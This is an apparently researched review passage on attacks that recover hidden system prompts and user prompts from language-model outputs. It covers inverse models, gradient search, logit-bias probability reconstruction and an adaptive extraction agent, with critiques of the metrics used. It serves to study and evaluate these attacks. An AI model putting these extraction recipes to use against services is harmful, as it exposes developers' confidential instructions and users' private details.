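Suhail and colleagues used the model trained on Qwen to invert replies from GPT-4o. The recovered prompts scored 82.3 on BERT F1, which compares words by the similarity of their embeddings. Qwen's own replies gave a slightly lower score, 80.7. But a match in meaning can be loose. In their published example, the recovered prompt is still about competitors' prices, but it is a different request. The user asked how to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies, while the recovered prompt was about "current and future trends" in pricing and how to increase market share.

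The inverse model can also produce several guesses from one reply. In another example about the same question, one of seven guesses was exactly right. An adversary wouldn't know which one, but could run each guess through the target model and see which makes the observed reply most likely.

### Searching for the prompt directly

The attacks described so far all use trained models to propose a prompt. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for a prompt that fits the output, using full access to the target model's weights. Its algorithm, SODA, can work from text alone or from text with logits.

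For text alone, the search assumes greedy decoding and tries to bring this sum down to zero:

Σᵢ [ maxₐ p(a | x′, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) − p(yᵢ | x′, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ]

Each term compares the most probable token under the candidate prompt x′ with the token in the reply. If the two tokens match at every position, the sum is zero and x′ reproduces the reply. With logits, the search instead compares the whole probability distribution at each position.

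SODA treats each unknown token as a mixture of every token in the vocabulary, starting with equal shares. It runs the mixtures through the model and adjusts the shares to reduce the sum. After each step, it takes the token with the largest share at each position and checks whether the sum for that text is zero. It also pulls the shares back toward equality at every step. Without this, the success rate fell from 79.5% to 20.0%. If the search gets stuck, it restarts from random values.

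The main test used TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and prompts of one to ten random tokens. SODA recovered 79.5% of the prompts exactly from the logits for a single output token, and 3.6% from 25 tokens of text. The next table covers an easier test, with prompts of at most three tokens and 1,000 search steps.

| Length of the observed reply | Text only | Text and the top logit at each position | All logits |
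|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.7% | 1.6% | 99.9% |
| 25 tokens | 14.8% | 43.8% | 96.2% |
| 100 tokens | 16.7% | 69.0% | 94.1% |

The text-only failures have two causes. When SODA saw a one-token reply, 98% of the prompts it found that fit the reply perfectly were wrong, much as many questions lead to "Bogota". That share dropped to 15% with 25 tokens and to zero with 50 or more, yet SODA still found fewer than one in five of the true prompts. Long replies therefore ruled out the wrong prompts that the search reached, but the search usually didn't reach the right one.

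Even with logits, success depends on length. SODA recovered all the random prompts with up to three tokens, 87% of those with seven and 14% of those with ten. Natural text is easier to recover. With 100 parallel searches, SODA recovered passages of up to 17 tokens from children's stories and up to 13 from Reddit comments. For Qwen-2.5-3B, a larger model, it recovered 42% of random five-token prompts and none with nine or ten. Many real user prompts are longer than any of these. The attacker must also know the prompt's length or try each possible length, and deployed services rarely use greedy decoding.

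Skapars and colleagues also trained inverse models on 25-token replies, which shows how much a prior can contribute. A model trained on random strings recovered 0.5% of random prompts exactly. A model trained on children's stories recovered 29.4% of story passages, but only 9.9% of Reddit passages and 0.2% of random strings. Model type and reply length were the same, so the difference comes from how predictable the prompts were and how well they matched the training text.

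### Private details or only the topic?

These attacks would usually expose what a user asked for and the general topic. They would expose a private detail mainly when the reply repeats or strongly implies it.

Suppose someone writes, "I have epilepsy. Write an email asking my manager for Friday off, and don't say why." The reply is a request for a day off. An attack might recover the request for an email, but nothing in the reply points to epilepsy, so the adversary should learn little about the user's health. If the email did mention epilepsy, any reader would see it without an attack, although inversion could still reveal that the user had supplied it. An attack is most useful when the reply gives indirect clues. For example, advice about driving and swimming alone might help the adversary narrow down a medical condition that the reply never names.

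Inv²A's published reconstructions fit this pattern. The attack recovered the list in "x = [5, 4, 3]" from an arithmetic request, where the reply probably repeated the numbers. It turned a question about the role of RNA in molecular genetics into one about the function of RNA. An email asking a travel agency about its services became one asking for a quote. In a database request, names that start with "A" became names that contain "A". Ye and colleagues also found that the encoder increased the decoder's attention to words that the prompt and the reply share. PTP likewise recovered the brand name Semilac from a reply that mentioned it.

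In the most direct test of private details, Skapars and colleagues ran SODA on 5,000 passages of 15 to 24 tokens containing invented names, passwords, card numbers and similar data. Working from logits, SODA placed 139 of about 20,300 private tokens correctly, or 0.7%, compared with 2.9% of ordinary tokens in the same passages. Nine of the 139 belonged to passwords, and SODA recovered no passage in full. The gap makes sense because an attack can often use context to guess a common word such as "the", but not a random password. The target was the small model trained on children's stories, so the exact rates may not apply to larger models.

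Names can be hard to recover even from probabilities. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, the attack recovered the form of a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* but changed the book to J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. The same error with patients' names would attribute one patient's question to another.

Most of the one-reply tests use general instructions with few personal facts, so their average scores can't show how often this happens. *PANOPTICON* (2026) provides a dataset of personal information for testing prompt inversion, but its experiment adapts Qu and colleagues' attack on activations. A test of text-only attacks would need to score details that appear in the reply separately from those that don't, because copying a name from the reply is much easier than recovering one that isn't there.

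## Recovering a system prompt from many ordinary replies

A customer who wants to know a chatbot's system prompt can ask it another question, which the reader of a forwarded email can't do. The basic attack for this setting is output2prompt (Zhang et al., 2024), which works from the text of replies to ordinary questions.

### Four questions and 64 short answers

The attack sends the service four requests, each for a numbered list of 16 items:

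1. short sentences that describe the assistant
2. example questions that a user could ask it
3. situations in which it would be useful
4. short sentences that compare it with ChatGPT

Each list item counts as one output, for a total of 64. The model writes all 16 items of a list in the same conversation so that they don't repeat each other. The requests draw out different information about the system prompt. The fourth should be especially useful, because an accurate comparison with plain ChatGPT has to include what the system prompt adds.

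The inverse model is a version of Google's T5. Its encoder turns the outputs into vectors, and its decoder generates the prompt from those vectors one token at a time. It has 222 million parameters and took about four hours to train on one graphics card.

### Why the encoder reads each output separately

The obvious way to use 64 outputs is to join them into one long text, but this takes a great deal of memory. In an encoder, attention compares every token with every other token. If there are n outputs of l tokens each, the joined text has nl tokens, and the number of comparisons is

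(nl)² = n²l²

Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a token in one output gains little from a comparison with a token in another, since the outputs are mostly independent of each other. Their encoder therefore processes each output on its own and places the results side by side:

h = Enc(y₁) ⊕ Enc(y₂) ⊕ … ⊕ Enc(yₙ)

Each output now needs l² comparisons, so n outputs need nl², which is fewer by a factor of n. For 64 outputs of 64 tokens, the number of comparisons falls from about 16.8 million to about 262,000 in each pass of attention.

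The decoder can still combine evidence from different outputs because it attends to all nl vectors each time it generates a token. The compute for that step grows only linearly with the number of vectors.

In a test with 16 outputs of 64 tokens, memory use fell by a factor of 4, from 29.6 GB to 7.4 GB. The number of comparisons fell by a factor of 16, but memory fell less, presumably because the model's weights and other stored values take up the same space either way. Using the freed memory to process more examples at a time also made training about five times as fast. With 128 outputs, the joined version would not fit on the 48 GB card.

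Separate encoding is somewhat less accurate than joint encoding. On user prompts, joint encoding reached a BLEU of 60.6 and recovered 25.0% of prompts exactly, compared with 56.8 and 21.1% for separate encoding. Averaging the vectors of all the outputs takes less compute but did much worse in training. The comparison doesn't cover system prompts. The loss could be larger there because the 16 items in a list are less independent than 16 separate replies.

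### Synthetic prompts and real ones

No large public collection of system prompts existed, so Zhang and colleagues made one. They collected the names and descriptions of 26,000 real GPT Store apps and asked GPT-3.5 to write a system prompt of about 200 tokens for each. They trained the inverse model on 25,000 of these and tested it on the other 1,000. GPT-3.5 was also the target model.

They then tried two collections of human-written prompts. One has 153 prompts that give a model a role, such as car mechanic, and the other has 79 English system prompts from real GPT Store apps. They tested the inverse model on each collection before and after further training on 50 prompts from that collection.

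| Test prompts | Further training | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Token F1 | Judge says "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | None | 98.1 | 36.8 | 73.8 | 99.0% |
| Role prompts | None | 83.9 | 2.1 | 28.8 | 77.2% |
| Role prompts | 50 prompts | 92.0 | 14.7 | 47.9 | 54.5% |
| Real GPT Store prompts | None | 89.9 | 6.4 | 37.6 | 65.5% |
| Real GPT Store prompts | 50 prompts | 88.8 | 5.6 | 36.3 | 62.1% |

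The first row's excellent-looking results came from an easy test. One model wrote all the synthetic prompts from the same instructions, so they share a length, an opening and many stock phrases. The inverse model learned this style and reproduced it even when the hidden prompt was written differently. For example, given replies from a role prompt about car repairs, it wrote a description of a "specialized GPT" and left an empty pair of quotation marks where the app's name should be.

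The real prompts are the better test, and a BLEU of 6.4 means very little of their wording was recovered. Only 29 real prompts remained for testing, and the two judge scores for them differ by a single prompt. The researchers also ran these prompts on GPT-3.5 themselves rather than attacking live apps. One of the published originals breaks off mid-sentence, so the scores may cover only the first 256 tokens of each prompt, the maximum length the inverse model handled.

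The reconstructed prompt for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, is an example of a BLEU this low. It includes the assistant's name and its main tasks, such as explaining code and generating tests. It omits the instructions to follow Microsoft's content policies, to plan in pseudocode first and to put the code in a single block. It also adds a sentence about training on large code repositories.

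### What does a cosine similarity of 90 mean?

A score of 89.9 out of 100 is hard to interpret without knowing what a reconstruction would score if the replies contained no information about the prompt. Jiang, Jin and He (2024) measured this baseline in *PromptKeeper*. They reran output2prompt on real GPT Store prompts with two open models as targets. They also ran it on replies that the same models gave without a system prompt, then scored the results against the prompts that the models had never received.

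| Target model | System prompt in place? | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 90.9 | 5.4 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 83.0 | 1.9 | 22.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 91.5 | 8.0 | 37.2 |
| Mistral 7B | No | 83.5 | 1.8 | 21.5 |

A reconstruction based on no information has a cosine score of about 83, because it, like the real prompt, describes an AI assistant in English. The useful part of the scale therefore runs from about 83 to 100, and the attack covers a little under half of it. The attack does get some information from the replies, since every score is higher when the prompt is in place.

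This control used the same embedding model as Zhang and colleagues, and its scores with the prompt in place are close to theirs. The baseline for the synthetic prompts could be higher still, because even unrelated synthetic prompts share so much wording.

### Other models and other lengths

An adversary may not know which model a service runs, so Zhang and colleagues tested the inverse model trained on GPT-3.5 on replies from four other models, using 200 synthetic prompts for each. BLEU stayed at 36.7 for Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, but fell to 30.6 for Llama 3, 20.2 for GPT-4 and 12.6 for Qwen1.5. Cosine similarity remained above 97 for all four. The attack still recovered the app's purpose on every model but lost most of the wording on some.

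The inverse model handled changes in prompt length less well. It was trained on prompts of about 200 tokens, and it produced about 200 tokens whatever the length of the original.

| Average length of the original | Average length of the reconstruction | Cosine similarity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 tokens | 173 tokens | 97.8 | 24.7 |
| 192 tokens | 182 tokens | 97.8 | 36.7 |
| 277 tokens | 191 tokens | 97.7 | 26.6 |
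| 433 tokens | 204 tokens | 97.4 | 14.0 |

The attack padded short prompts and condensed long ones. BLEU's brevity penalty accounts for nearly all of the drop in score on long prompts. The penalty is usually exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the original and c the length of the reconstruction. At the average lengths, it is 0.95 for the 192-token prompts and 0.33 for the 433-token ones, which alone would lower a BLEU of 36.7 to about 13. The attack's text was therefore about as accurate for the long prompts as for the shorter ones, but it left out more than half of each long prompt on average.

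The omission barely lowers cosine similarity. That may be fine for someone who wants the gist, but a score of 97.4 gives almost no indication of whether the reconstruction of a long prompt includes a particular rule.

### How many outputs are enough?

Zhang and colleagues measured how reconstruction quality grows with the number of outputs, but only for user prompts. They repeatedly sampled outputs for the same prompt from the chat version of Llama 2. Two outputs were enough to exceed the 93.5 cosine similarity of the earlier attack on next-token probabilities, and 32 were enough to exceed its BLEU score of 53.4. Quality barely changed between 64 and 256 outputs, with BLEU rising from 56.8 to 57.7 and cosine similarity falling from 96.8 to 96.5.

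There are two reasons not to read this as a rule that 64 outputs are enough for a system prompt.

First, resampling repeats one request, whereas the attack on system prompts makes four different ones. New questions can reveal what resampling misses, so the curve for varied questions might keep rising for longer. It might also flatten sooner if the first list already reveals the app's purpose and the other three mostly repeat it.

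The second is that the inverse model was trained on exactly 64 outputs per prompt, so it may not have been able to make use of 256. The plateau could therefore reflect the training as much as a limit on the information in the replies. Training a separate inverse model for each number of outputs would settle this.

### Eight replies instead of 64 items

Ye and colleagues also tested Inv²A on system prompts, using 15,000 prompts from the same synthetic collection for training and 500 for testing. The target model was Llama 2. For each prompt, they sent the model eight queries and collected one reply to each. Like output2prompt, Inv²A encodes the replies separately. For a fair comparison, they retrained output2prompt on the same eight replies per prompt.

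| Attack | Hidden prompts | Replies | BLEU | Token F1 | Cosine similarity | Judge says "yes" | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inv²A | System | 8 | 24.3 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 94.2% | 0.4% |
| Output2prompt | System | 8 | 21.3 | 49.9 | 91.4 | 79.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with four examples | System | 8 | 11.0 | 42.0 | 82.6 | 72.8% | 0% |
| Inv²A | User | 1 | 41.8 | 65.9 | 82.1 | 74.5% | 10.4% |

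Inv²A leads on every measure for system prompts, most clearly with the judge. Its exact matches amount to two prompts out of 500.

The hidden prompts are different, so the BLEU and exact match scores in the last row don't show that one reply is more useful than eight. Most of the user prompts are short instructions, while a system prompt may set a role, a tone and limits on what the model should discuss. Ye and colleagues attribute the lower scores on system prompts to this length and complexity.

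Exact-match scores drop the most as prompts get longer. If an attack got each token right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would recover an entire 10-token prompt about 82% of the time, but an entire 200-token prompt less than 2% of the time.

Cosine similarity and the judge's score, by contrast, are higher for system prompts. This isn't evidence that extra replies help either, because the synthetic prompts resemble one another so closely. Measuring the benefit of extra replies would require running the attack on the same system prompts with one, two, four and eight replies, which neither paper does.

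Output2prompt's BLEU of 21.3 is also well below the 36.8 in its original test, even though the prompts come from the same collection. The cause of the drop is unclear because the number of outputs was smaller and the target model, queries, temperature, amount of training data and length of training also changed.

The published reconstructions are readable and mostly sensible. One original prompt describes a "Senior Companion", a chatbot for older people. The recovered version keeps the friendly tone, simple language and reminiscing, but leaves out the reminders about medication and appointments and adds conversations about current events.

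### What ordinary questions miss

Some omissions result from the choice of questions, and more training would not fix them. One system prompt switches from a historical analyst to a futuristic technologist at the word "CHANGE", and Zhang and colleagues expect their attack to recover only the analyst role.

That is a prediction, not an experimental result, and it may be slightly too pessimistic about their four requests. The model has the whole system prompt in its context when it describes itself, so it might mention that it can switch roles. But a developer could easily tell it not to.

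Most conditional rules are easier to trigger than a secret word. A support bot might offer a discount only to customers who say they want to cancel. If one ordinary question in a hundred triggers a rule, eight random questions will miss it 92% of the time, 64 will miss it 53% of the time, and 300 will miss it about 5% of the time. The chance of triggering a rule stays close to zero if it depends on a keyword that nobody would type by accident.

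A related problem arises when the system prompt changes. Jiang and colleagues describe services that choose or complete the prompt after receiving the user's message, such as a help desk that alternates between a troubleshooting persona and a billing persona. Replies to different questions may then depend on different hidden prompts, and an attack that pools the replies could blend two prompts into one that the service never used.

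Zhang and colleagues also note that their attack may fail to recover exactly any worked examples that a system prompt gives the model to imitate. The replies would reflect these examples but might never quote them.

### Does a functional copy count as recovery?

For cloning an app, Zhang and colleagues would count a prompt with the same meaning as a success. Yang and colleagues go further and define their goal entirely in terms of behavior. In PRSA, their attack on marketplaces and apps, the adversary looks for the substitute prompt p that maximizes

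M(F(p, x), y)

Here x is a visible input, y is its output, F is the target model, and M measures how similar two outputs are. The original prompt doesn't appear in the formula.

But a substitute can fit one example too closely. If the visible input is "running shoes" and the output is an advertisement, the adversary might guess "Write an advertisement for running shoes", which would not work for other products. PRSA therefore has a second stage that finds words tied to the visible input and masks them. Yang and colleagues report success rates of up to 48% against GPT Store apps from a single query.

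How closely a recovered prompt matches the original's wording can differ surprisingly from how closely it reproduces the original's behavior. Suhail and colleagues fed recovered user prompts back into the target model, Qwen3-0.6B, and compared the new replies with the originals.

| Attack | Similarity of the prompts | Similarity of the replies |
|---|---|---|
| PTP | 86.1 | 88.1 |
| Output2prompt | 89.4 | 86.2 |
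| Li and Klabjan's search | 65.3 | 88.8 |

The numbers are cosine similarities. Li and Klabjan's search produced the prompts least like the originals, but the replies to those prompts were about as close to the original replies as any other method's. The search selects candidate prompts by how well their replies match the observed ones, which makes this result less surprising. Comparing replies in this way is an easier test than a cloned app would face, because each prompt had to reproduce only the reply that the attack started from, while a copied system prompt has to work on inputs that the adversary never saw.

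Chen and colleagues come closer to that harder test, because they compare services on hundreds of exam questions and similar tasks. Their method for detecting stolen prompts had an AUC of at least 0.889 on all six tasks, even after a language model had completely rewritten the copies. Prompts that do the same job affect the replies in similar ways, whatever their wording, so the replies may contain too little information about the wording for anyone to recover it.

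The evidence that output2prompt makes good functional copies is weaker, because it rests on GPT-4o's comparison of the recovered and original prompts, and nobody ran the recovered ones. Zhang and colleagues say the attack succeeds more than 75% of the time on new collections by this measure, but without further training it scored 77.2% on role prompts and only 65.5% on real GPT Store prompts. Further training on role prompts raised every other score but lowered the GPT-4o score to 54.5%, which they attribute to noise in GPT-4o's answers.

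Whether a copy is good enough depends on why someone wants the prompt. A competitor who wants a similar product can accept different wording and a few missing rules. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) treats this kind of imitation mainly as a threat to intellectual property. It describes the risk as broader when the service discloses its actual instructions, because that can also expose sensitive details and weaken security.

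For an auditor, a reconstructed prompt that produces similar replies may not be enough. Suppose a lender's chatbot has a hidden instruction to steer certain customers toward a more expensive loan. A reconstruction that reads "You are a helpful loan assistant" might produce the same behavior in nearly every conversation, yet omit the one instruction that matters to the auditor. It would count as a successful clone, but calling it a recovered prompt would be misleading.

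### Few tests on recent models

Most of these results come from models that are now old, and very few published tests use newer ones. Ye and colleagues published in 2025 but used Llama 2 for system prompts. Jiang and colleagues targeted small open models from 2024. Suhail and colleagues reran output2prompt in 2026 on a newer but very small model, and only for user prompts.

The closest thing to a test on recent commercial models is Chen and colleagues' 2026 study, which used only ordinary questions with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-plus. The choice of system prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in replies on average, so these models' replies still clearly reflect their instructions. But the test can't reconstruct an unknown prompt, and the study doesn't include the largest models.

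Newer target models could be easier or harder to attack. If a model follows its instructions more closely, its replies should reveal more about them, but its developer may also have trained it to reveal less about its configuration. Attackers probably have better tools now. Zhang and colleagues required an inverse model under the adversary's own control, and theirs had only 222 million parameters. An adversary can now meet that requirement by running a much stronger open model on private hardware. Nobody appears to have measured how much this would improve recovery.

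## Stronger signals and adversarial questions

Some programming interfaces return next-token probabilities, which reveal much more about the prompt than the one token the model generates. A user can also ask the model directly for its instructions. Both approaches make it harder to count the "outputs" an adversary has used.

### Inverting a single list of probabilities

Morris and colleagues tested how much information about the prompt remains in Llama 2's 32,000 next-token probabilities. They replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym, then compared the model's probabilities for the two versions at later points in the text. The KL divergence, which depends mostly on the likely tokens, can fall to zero as the distance from the changed word grows. But a bit-by-bit comparison of the stored numbers still showed differences, and much of that information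 was in the probabilities of tokens the model would almost never pick.

The inverse model is a version of T5 with 222 million parameters. T5 expects a sequence of vectors, so the attack takes the logarithm of each probability, cuts the list into 42 pieces of 768 numbers, and passes each piece through its own small network. Compressing the whole list into a smaller vector loses most of the information, and lowered BLEU from 38.5 to 4.1 in a reduced version of the experiment.

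A variant of the attack tuned for Llama 2's chat version recovered 23.4% of prompts exactly on that model. The standard attack recovered 17.0%, according to Nazir and colleagues.

The attack needs nearly the whole list of token probabilities. The 1,000 most likely tokens hold 98% of the probability on average, but an inverse model given only those reached a BLEU of 21.4 in the reduced experiment, compared with 38.5 for all 32,000 tokens and 4.6 for the top ten. An interface that returns only the five or twenty most likely tokens therefore gives this attack very little information to work with.

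Even with the full list, the attack recovers names poorly. Morris and colleagues inserted personal details into prompts and checked which ones the attack recovered. For the chat model and one of their two sets of biographies, it got 84% of countries and 65% of nationalities right, but only 6% of first names and 2% of last names. In one example, it reconstructed a question about whether "Andrejs Kisins" likes dogs as a question about "André".

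### Rebuilding the list through an interface

Few services return all the probabilities, but some let the user set a logit bias, a number that the service adds to one token's logit before it picks the next token. With the temperature at zero, the service always returns the token with the highest logit. Morris and colleagues use these two settings to work out the rest of the list:

1. Request one token without any bias, and note which token wins.
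2. Choose another token i and add a bias to it. If the original winner still comes back, the bias is too small. If token i comes back, it is large enough.
3. Keep halving the range until it contains little more than the smallest bias that makes token i win.
4. Do the same for every other token in the vocabulary.

Suppose the true gap between the two logits is 6.3. A bias of 8 makes token i win, 4 and 6 do not, and 7 does. Four queries have narrowed the gap to between 6 and 7, and each further query halves the range again. If bᵢ is the smallest bias that works for token i, and the winner's own b is 0, the probabilities are

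pᵢ = exp(−bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−bⱼ)

The number of queries is roughly the vocabulary size times the number of bits of precision. At 16 bits, recovering Llama 2's list takes 32,000 × 16, or 512,000 queries, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's would take about 1.6 million. The adversary therefore runs the hidden prompt about half a million times to get Llama 2's list, although a paper can fairly describe the result as one vector from one position in one reply. A count of outputs is not very informative here without a count of queries.

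There is a cheaper route if the interface also reports the chosen token's probability after the bias. Finlayson, in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, describes how to rebuild the list with one call per token. If a bias of b raises a token's probability to p′, its original probability was

p = p′ / (p′ + eᵇ(1 − p′))

For example, if a bias that multiplies the token's odds by 99 raises its probability to 50%, its original probability was 1%. This reduces the number of queries needed for Llama 2 to about 32,000. Sampling many replies and counting the tokens works much less well, because a token with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million samples.

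Training is the larger obstacle, because the inverse model learned from lists for about 2.3 million known prompts. Collecting those by binary search would take more than a trillion queries, so the adversary realistically needs its own copy of the target model to train on. Training on a similar model works much less well. An inverse model trained on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 had a token F1 of 75.8 on that model, but only 43.1 on the 70-billion-parameter version.

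### Why a few thousand values are enough

Nazir and colleagues found that most of those queries are unnecessary. The model computes all its logits from one hidden state h, a vector with D entries. The logit of token i is wᵢ · h, where wᵢ is that token's row in the model's final matrix. Softmax divides every token's value by the same sum, so the sum cancels when one log probability is subtracted from another:

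log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

Each difference is one linear equation in the D unknown entries of h. D independent equations determine h, and h determines the rest of the list. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, D is 4,096, so 4,097 well-chosen probabilities are enough to compute all 32,000.

An adversary who doesn't know the final matrix can't solve for h itself. But the differences still give h multiplied by some fixed matrix, which an inverse model can learn to use. In practice, the attack uses D + 100 randomly chosen tokens, because some tokens have such similar rows that their equations add almost no information.

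For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack needs about 4,600 values per position instead of 100,277, based on an estimate of that model's hidden size. It could therefore cover 21 positions in a reply with fewer values than the older method needed for one.

In principle, the probabilities almost always identify the prompt, but it can still be hard to find. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that attacks on probabilities usually return approximate text. Their algorithm, which is given the hidden states at every position, recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly.

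### What later tokens reveal

Nazir and colleagues used this to build an attack called PILS, for "prompt inversion from logprob sequences". It collects the compressed list at each step of the reply and gives the whole sequence to the inverse model. A model may not use some part of the prompt until well into its reply, so the first list alone can miss it. In one example, "felt" and "afraid" became recoverable only after several steps. The word "fear" in the reply gave away "afraid", but "felt" became recoverable without a similar word in the reply.

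The table shows results on general instructions to the chat version of Llama 2.

| Steps used in training | Steps used in the attack | Exact match | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24.3% | 55.3 |
| 16 | 16 | 40.5% | 71.8 |
| 16 | 32 | 45.4% | 75.8 |
| 32 | 32 | 47.0% | 76.5 |
| 32 | 64 | 51.1% | 79.4 |

Zhang and colleagues' method, working from the text of 64 sampled replies, recovered 21.1% of this kind of prompt exactly. The probabilities along one 64-token reply were thus far more useful for recovering prompts than the text of 64 separate replies. But an outsider would need far more queries to get them, about 4.3 million for 64 steps at 4,196 values per step and 16 queries per value. A bias that applies to the whole reply can change an earlier token, so the adversary also needs a way to hold the beginning of the reply fixed. PILS assumes that the values are available at every step.

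The 51% figure also depends on the prompts and the model. Exact recovery reached 60.5% on coding requests from outside the training data, but was 13.0% on Anthropic HH. For Llama 3, a newer target, the best result on general instructions was 32.6%.

System prompts were much harder to recover. On real GPT Store prompts given to Llama 2, PILS reached a BLEU of 10.8, compared with 6.3 for output2prompt, and further training on 50 similar prompts raised it to 16.4. Nazir and colleagues think system prompts are harder because developers train chat models not to reveal them. Length probably matters too, since most of the training prompts were only a sentence or two long. PILS therefore works best on short user requests, but someone who can query a service repeatedly usually wants its system prompt.

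PILS also transfers poorly to other models. When trained on data from Llama 2 and tested on Mistral 7B, it had a token F1 of 37.7, compared with 61.0 for output2prompt. An inverse model given probabilities may learn quirks of one target, whereas one given only text has to rely on clues that other targets share.

### Which interfaces still return the values?

In 2026, the large American developers offer less than these attacks need. OpenAI's API reference still describes a logit bias, from −100 to 100, and an option to return log probabilities, but support varies by model. Developers in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* report that OpenAI's "reasoning" models have not returned log probabilities since o1-preview. Contributors to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got some log probabilities from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 returned the top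 five at each position. Several later models gave an error when asked for more than one, although a request for twenty later worked on GPT-5.4.

The bias may no longer help either. A developer in *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens* says it doesn't affect the probabilities OpenAI returns, which would rule out the method that uses one call per token. The same developer found that the bias had no effect on the replies. If that is generally true, the binary search would fail too, but this result comes from one person's test and contradicts the documentation.

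Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform. J_Kvt later asked why they had disappeared, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and was told that Gemini 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. They still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists the log probability and logit bias settings as "ignored".

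Companies that host other developers' models may offer more of these settings. Weights & Biases, for example, still lists all of them in its reference. A listed setting may not work with every model, but the attack looks most practical on hosts like this.

Even there, the person who can change the settings is usually the developer who wrote the system prompt. A customer of the finished chatbot gets only a text box. The attack makes sense only if a service adds a hidden prompt to each request and also passes the customer's settings through to the model. Morris and colleagues assume this arrangement, but it seems uncommon.

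### Asking the model for its instructions

The second approach is to get the model to state its system prompt, and it requires only a text box. Attackers may ask directly, present the request as part of a different task, or work up to it over several messages.

Morris and colleagues tried 20 handwritten requests of this kind on Llama 2. On the base version, which tends to repeat the text it has just read, the best request recovered 36.5% of general instructions word for word, more than their probability-based attack. On the chat version, which also had an instruction not to reveal its prompt, none of the 20 recovered any prompt word for word.

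When a model refuses a question, an attacker with a fixed list can only ask the next one, while an adaptive attacker can read the refusal and change the approach. Language models now make this adaptation easy to automate.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, tested such an agent on 41 commercially available models in January 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-codex. The agent has 14 techniques that take one message and 14 that take several. After each attempt it ranks them by

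r + √2 × √(ln N / n)

where r is a technique's success rate so far, n is how often the agent has tried it, and N is the total number of attempts. The first term favors techniques that have worked, and the second favors those it has hardly tried. The agent gets up to 20 attempts per model, but an attempt can be a long conversation. GPT-5.2-codex took one with 11 turns, so "20 attempts" may mean many more than 20 replies.

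The formula probably contributes little within a single attack. In the published pseudocode, the agent stops at its first success, so until then every technique has a success rate of zero and the least-tried one ranks first. Most of the adaptation to a particular model must come from the agent's reasoning about the replies. Adaptation was also rarely necessary, because the first attempt counted as a success for 85% of the models.

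### How do you check a prompt you have never seen?

Zheng and colleagues report success on all 41 models, but for most of them they had no true prompt to compare with. Instead, they repeated one technique, tried others, and used an embedding model to score how similar the answers were. They counted an average similarity of at least 0.7 as a successful extraction, a threshold they chose after looking at the scores. With a threshold of 0.80, 73% of the models would count as successes, and with 0.85, 46% would.

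Answers can agree without coming from a hidden prompt. A chat model trained to be helpful and avoid harm is likely to describe itself that way however the question is worded. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers. A plain request often contains no system prompt unless the sender writes one, so some of the 41 models may have had no system prompt to extract.

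The recovered texts fit this worry. Only one, from xAI's Grok, contained the prompt's actual wording. Another 12 had detailed rules, and the remaining 28 gave little more than an identity and generic guidelines. Eleven models named the wrong company as their developer, an error that a real system prompt would be unlikely to contain. The paper's summary, which describes full or nearly complete recovery throughout, is much too strong. A useful control would be to run the agent on models that definitely have no system prompt and see how many pass.

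The cases with an independent copy of the prompt are more convincing. xAI had published Grok's prompt, and the extracted version had a similarity of 0.89 to it. The agent also extracted the prompts of the main agent and four subagents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, 6,973 tokens in all. Someone else had recovered these prompts from the software package, and one subagent's extracted prompt had a similarity of 0.94 to that copy. The prompts of Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI are in public source code, and the extracted versions had similarities of 0.87 and 0.67 to them, respectively.

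Zheng and colleagues also found that agreement and accuracy rose together in conversations with a known prompt, with a correlation of 0.94. This supports using agreement to estimate accuracy when a prompt exists, but it doesn't help determine whether one exists.

The comparison of methods used four models, all given the same known prompt of 1,168 tokens, and allowed three attempts. The scores are cosine similarities to the true prompt. Raccoon is a published catalogue of fixed requests.

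| Method | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive agent | 0.752 | 0.812 | 0.756 | 0.727 |
| Raccoon | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.757 | 0.701 |
| Output2prompt | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.673 | 0.360 |

The agent's scores vary less between easy and hard targets, as the paper stresses, but the fixed requests did much better on two models, no worse on a third, and slightly worse on GPT-4o. In a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4, an agent that just asked plainly scored 0.80 after three attempts, while the full agent scored 0.76. With more attempts, the full agent moved ahead, reaching 0.87 after five and 0.89 after ten, while plain asking stayed at 0.80. So adaptation helps most when the easy requests have failed and the attacker can keep trying.

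### Agents that show only their actions

Many newer services don't show the user everything the model writes. An assistant that operates a web browser may produce a plan and a series of tool calls, but the user sees only a click or a few typed words. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its description of the problem. The model's reply is still y ~ f(x ⊕ u), but the adversary sees g(y), where g is whatever the software does to the reply before showing it. Ten such outputs could contain less information than one ordinary paragraph.

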